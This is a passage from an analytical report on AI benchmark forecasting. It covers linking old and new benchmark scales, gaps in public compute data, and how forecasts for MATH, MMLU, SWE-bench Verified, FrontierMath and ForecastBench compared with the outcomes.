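Each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 25%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller difference. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference would take 23 shared models for the MMLU comparison and 31 for METR's, given the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing models from across the whole range of scores could reduce these numbers. A 10% difference matters because, with a slope of 1.1, tenfold growth on the old scale becomes 12.6-fold growth on the new one.

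Such links are easier to make while the old models are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because companies had withdrawn some and others would have needed major changes to the agent software.

Epoch AI avoids joining the old and new FrontierMath scores directly by entering the two versions in its capability index as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. For its combined mathematics index, it estimates the difficulty of individual questions together with the models' ability. Both methods use far more data than a comparison of six or seven models, but they rely on the single-ability assumption discussed earlier.

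### Gaps in the public record

Compute-based forecasts also need two measurements of the same model. Costa checked how often both are public for 62 models released up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 were closed and 35 had open weights.

Training compute estimates existed for all 35 open-weight models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and for none of the closed models from 2026. METR time horizons existed for 26 models, all closed. A curve relating compute to time horizon would therefore rest on the seven models that had both, none of which were open-weight or from 2026.

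The gaps are systematic, so a curve fitted to the remaining models describes an earlier period and a different set of developers.

The audit also counted 71 quantitative results, of which 52, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa measures this concentration by adding the squares of each source's share, which gives 0.542, equivalent to 1.85 sources of equal size. The 52 results are not independent confirmations of a trend, because they share tasks, methods and statistical choices, and an error in any of these could affect all of them.

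These percentages describe only Costa's selection, not AI evaluation as a whole. He chose the models partly for an analysis of compute and capability, and the record contains only 62 benchmark results, compared with 1,324 in Ho and colleagues' index. The shortage of models with both compute and horizon data is harder to dismiss, because collecting more ordinary benchmark scores would not supply either figure.

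### Measuring models after saturation

After a benchmark saturates, the models' transcripts, which record how they solved each task, may still contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether these transcripts can predict ability on harder tasks.

The experiment recreated saturation with past data. For each half-year, the researchers selected the tasks that the best three models from the previous half-year had all solved. They gave each prediction method only the correct transcripts from these easy tasks, then compared its predictions with the true ability scores from the remaining, harder tasks.

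The best method was pairwise judging, in which an AI model compares two transcripts and decides which shows greater ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for the baseline. This is the study's 5.3-fold improvement. The typical miss (RMSE) fell by a factor of 2.3, from 1.17 to 0.51. Methods based on text features, embeddings or separate scores for each transcript did not do significantly better than the baseline.

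The baseline is also easy to beat because it gives every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which amounts to forecasting no progress. The study does not compare pairwise judging with a simple extrapolation of past gains, so it does not show whether transcripts would improve on an ordinary trend forecast. By domain, the improvement was significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

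Pairwise judging could eventually extend a series after its scores reach the ceiling, but it failed at the most important break in the data. With models from late 2024 as references, it underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for models from the same period without reasoning training. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37, so the length or style of that text cannot fully explain the error.

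## How dated benchmark forecasts turned out

Forecasting a benchmark score for a set future date is a harder test than a backtest, because the person who runs a backtest already knows how the series continued. Forecasters have made such predictions for AI benchmarks since at least 2021. Most came from people rather than formulas, so they include judgment about coming models as well as extrapolation from a few scores.

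### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions and competed for prize money. Ajeya Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence, recounts the first year's results. On MATH, where the best score had been about 7%, the forecasters predicted 12.7% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The record on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, they expected a rise from 44% to 57.1%, and the record reached 67.5%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Their forecasts for the other two benchmarks, on image and video recognition, were off by less than four points.

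The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva, which appeared on the forecasts' target date. The previous record was 7%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). If the target date had been one day earlier, the MATH forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

No growth curve could have predicted this jump, because the series had barely moved from 7%. Google had trained an existing language model further on mathematical text and had it write out its reasoning. Google also sampled many answers to each question and kept the most common one, which alone added almost 17 points.

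Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. He extrapolated past progress, allowing for a slowdown, then listed possible improvements and estimated how many points each might add. His median for MATH was 73%, with an 80% interval from 55% to 90%, and the outcome was 69.6%, at his 41st percentile. His median for MMLU was 82%, and the outcome was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Steinhardt judges that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly again on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in July 2022.

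In a separate tournament in 2022, superforecasters (generalists with strong track records) at first gave 55% as their 95th percentile for the record MATH score in 2024. The record passed 69% a year before the date they were forecasting. They had not taken Minerva into account, although it came out at about the time their first forecasts were due.

Steinhardt also estimated where the 2023 gain on MATH came from. He attributed about 11 points to a larger model with better training and more data, and 8 points to further training on worked solutions. He subtracted one point because the new model had less specialised mathematical training. This breakdown is partly guesswork, since OpenAI published little about how it trained GPT-4. Still, he had named most of these sources in advance, and a curve fitted to two scores cannot identify them.

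### The survey on 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that asked people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered it, and Epoch AI analysed the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group expected fast progress.

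| Benchmark | Score at start | Median forecast | Outcome | Miss | 80% intervals that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points too high | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points too low | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points too low | 76.5% |

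On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.

On average, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome. The nearly 700 intervals cover only five outcomes, so one surprising result makes many of them miss together. This makes them much weaker evidence of good calibration than 700 forecasts of separate outcomes would be.

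The close match on FrontierMath is partly a coincidence, because the combined median of 40% mixes two groups of forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the reported record rose from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points below the outcome before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterward, which implies medians of roughly 10% and 50%. The second group also started from OpenAI's own figure for o3, whereas the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

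Some respondents forecast a score of about 90% on SWE-bench Verified, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-curve. They started from o3's reported 71.7%, which Binksmith and colleagues did not count because o3 had five attempts at each task. The eligible record was still only about 70% in May 2025. The respondents' curve was reasonable but too early, as the record reached 87.6% in April 2026, less than four months after the date they were forecasting for.

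Other forecasts for this benchmark were also too high. Pimpale and colleagues forecast 87% for January 2026, which was 6 points too high. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, the record rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, gives the actual figure as 74.5% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

Epoch AI found the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified puzzling. It doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores near 80%, and noted that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 later scored 97.0%, so a forecaster who used 87% as the ceiling would have set it ten points too low.

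Respondents made the opposite error on Cybench. Few explained their forecasts, but those who did often described the tasks as hard without extrapolating from past scores. Many also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The survey added to the miss by giving the record as 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.11 in log-odds from 35%. The same gain from 45% would have given 71%, so the outdated starting score may explain almost half of the 20-point miss.

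The outcomes for RE-Bench and OSWorld are less certain than they appear in the table. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have scored higher. A few respondents forecast more than 1.82, the average of the tasks' estimated maximum scores, apparently without considering that limit. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its final score is not strictly comparable with the starting score of 24.5%.

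### No change, a straight line and a logistic curve

A no-change, or naive, forecast repeats the current record, so it can never be too high, and over a year it is usually too low. A straight line and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% are harder to beat. The next table compares all three with the human forecasts. The line and the logistic curve use two record scores where dated figures exist, such as GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 and 67.5% in March 2022 for MMLU.

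| Benchmark and date | No change | Straight line | Logistic | Human forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9 | – | – | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44 | – | – | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 50.3 | 83 | 88 | 73 | 69.6 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 67.5 | 85 | 81 | 82 | 86.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified, December 2025 | 55.0 | 120 | 95 | 88 | 80.9 |
| OSWorld, December 2025 | 24.5 | 43 | 54 | 60 | 72.6 |
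| Cybench, December 2025 | 35 | – | – | 62 | 82 |
| FrontierMath, December 2025 | 2.0 | – | – | 40 | 40.7 |

The human forecasts for June 2023 are Steinhardt's, and the other human forecasts are from groups. On all eight questions, the human forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, with an average error of 12 points compared with 33. On the four questions where all methods apply, the average error was 7 points for the human forecasts, 14 for the logistic curve and 21 for the straight line. Capping the line at 100% would reduce its average error to 16 points. The line was the most accurate method only on MMLU, where it missed by about one point.

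Four questions are too few to establish a ranking, and curves through two data points are the crudest versions of these methods. People could also use information that was not in the curves, such as news of coming models. But they did not always beat the simplest rule, which is to predict no change. For mid-2025, repeating the 72% that *AI 2027* started from would have missed the SWE-bench record by 2.5 points, while the scenario's forecast missed by 10.5.

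### Wrong curve or new method

A forecast can miss because its curve has the wrong shape or because the pace of progress changes. On all four questions forecast with both a straight line and a logistic curve, the two missed in the same direction, so switching from one to the other would not have removed the error.

The straight-line forecast for OSWorld was about 30 points too low. A logistic curve reduces that error by 11 points, and the remaining 19 reflect faster progress or the changed tasks. The shape of the curve matters more on SWE-bench Verified, where the straight line gave an impossible forecast of 120%, 39 points too high. A logistic curve removes 25 of those points, and the other 14 remain because progress slowed from its rapid pace in late 2024.

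The forecast for MATH in 2022 was wrong almost entirely because of new methods. The earlier scores contained no sign of Minerva's techniques, so a longer series would hardly have helped. By contrast, the forecast of a plateau in METR's time horizons was wrong because of the shape of the fitted curve, which levelled off while the actual trend continued.

Reasoning training had a mixed effect on the 2025 forecasts. The survey opened about two months after the first reasoning model came out, so respondents had little data from the faster growth that later appeared in Epoch AI's capability index. This could explain why they underestimated progress on Cybench and OSWorld. Reasoning training also explains most of the jump on FrontierMath, which made earlier forecasts too low and later ones too high. On SWE-bench Verified, however, some respondents forecast too much progress because they expected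 reasoning models to do especially well.

A new method can also make a test easier than it looked. Respondents with low forecasts for OSWorld tended to think its tasks required skill with images, a weakness of language models. Epoch AI considers the need for image skills overstated, because models can do much of the test without the graphical interface.

### When AI would match top human forecasters

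ForecastBench tests AI systems on yes-or-no questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gave scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters, where lower is better. The best model score was improving by about 0.016 a year. Extrapolating the trend in a straight line put models level with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

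Dividing the remaining gap by the yearly improvement gives 15 months from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, or May 2026, half a year before the published date. The fitted line probably gives a later date because GPT-4.5 did better than the trend. Over such a small gap, the forecast depends little on the choice of curve but clearly depends on whether it starts from the latest record or the fitted line.

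Bastani and colleagues also projected each half of the test separately, expecting parity in June 2026 on questions generated from data series and in March 2026 on questions from prediction markets. Both dates come before the November date for the overall score, even though that score is the average of the two halves. The record belonged to o3 on the data questions and to GPT-4.5 on the market questions, so overall parity required a single model that was good at both.

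The market result was also partly an artefact, because GPT-4.5's prompt included the current market forecasts and the model largely copied them (correlation 0.994).

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the January 2026 update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, kept November 2026 as the central date and narrowed the interval to between January 2026 and November 2027. It moved the date for market questions from March to August.

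In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Systems had reached parity on the data questions in May, one month before the projected date. On market questions, a system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. If July counts as the date of overall parity, the projected date was four months too late, but July was well within the projection's interval. A no-change forecast would have predicted no parity.

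Whether July counts is disputed. A test of equal accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data do not separate the two, though this does not prove that they are equally accurate. The human forecasts date from 2024 and cover different questions, so the comparison depends on a chain of models linking the two sets. In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute itself acknowledges that the old baseline grows less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

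*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 human and AI forecasters with the market prices they had received. None had beaten the price after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so their parity in the ranking on market questions may largely mean that both stay near the market price.

A test with new human forecasts supports near-parity between bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

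The systems that reached parity also differed from most of those used to fit the original line. The October data came mainly from models with basic prompts and no access to news, while Cassi's system searches for current information and combines several models. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated that ordinary models were about six months behind specialised systems and predicted that ordinary models would match top humans by the end of the year. If they do, the straight-line forecast will have been roughly right for them too.

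### Forecasts for 2026

The 2025 survey's organisers ran a new one for 2026, which closed on 25 January, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Respondents forecast the state of AI on 31 December 2026, so there are no final results yet.

Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, copied some of the questions. In April, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. Epoch AI's straight-line trend gives 170 at the turn of the year, with an upper limit of 176, so traders expected somewhat faster growth than the trend. In March, the odds on *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of 3.9 months, close to METR's November estimate of 3.6.

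Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey despite overestimating most benchmarks, published her 2026 forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the capability index was 169, almost exactly what its recent growth of 15.5 points a year implied. She converted this into about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, then lowered that estimate to 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. Extending a straight line from o3's 24% through the 40.7% of December 2025 gives 57%.

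By June, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave a 99% chance of a score of at least 80% on these tiers. The straight-line forecast therefore looks far too low, and Cotra's estimate may be too low as well. Epoch AI's repair of the test that month also raised scores, so the comparison is less clean.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel made more cautious forecasts. On the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from scores published soon after the survey that this was a substantial underestimate.

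The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting value of 1.5 hours on 20 April and median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. In effect, all three groups forecast a return to the older, slower trend. Doubling every 196 days, METR's long-run pace for the 50% horizon, would give 3.7 hours, while doubling every 3.6 months would give about 7.5.

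After Claude Opus 4.6's result in February, Cotra, by contrast, raised her forecast for the 50% horizon at the end of the year from 24 hours to more than 100 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR's November figure was 27 hours, and with less than a month of the year left, her original forecast is much closer than the revision. As with FrontierMath after o3, a single large jump led to a forecast that was too high.
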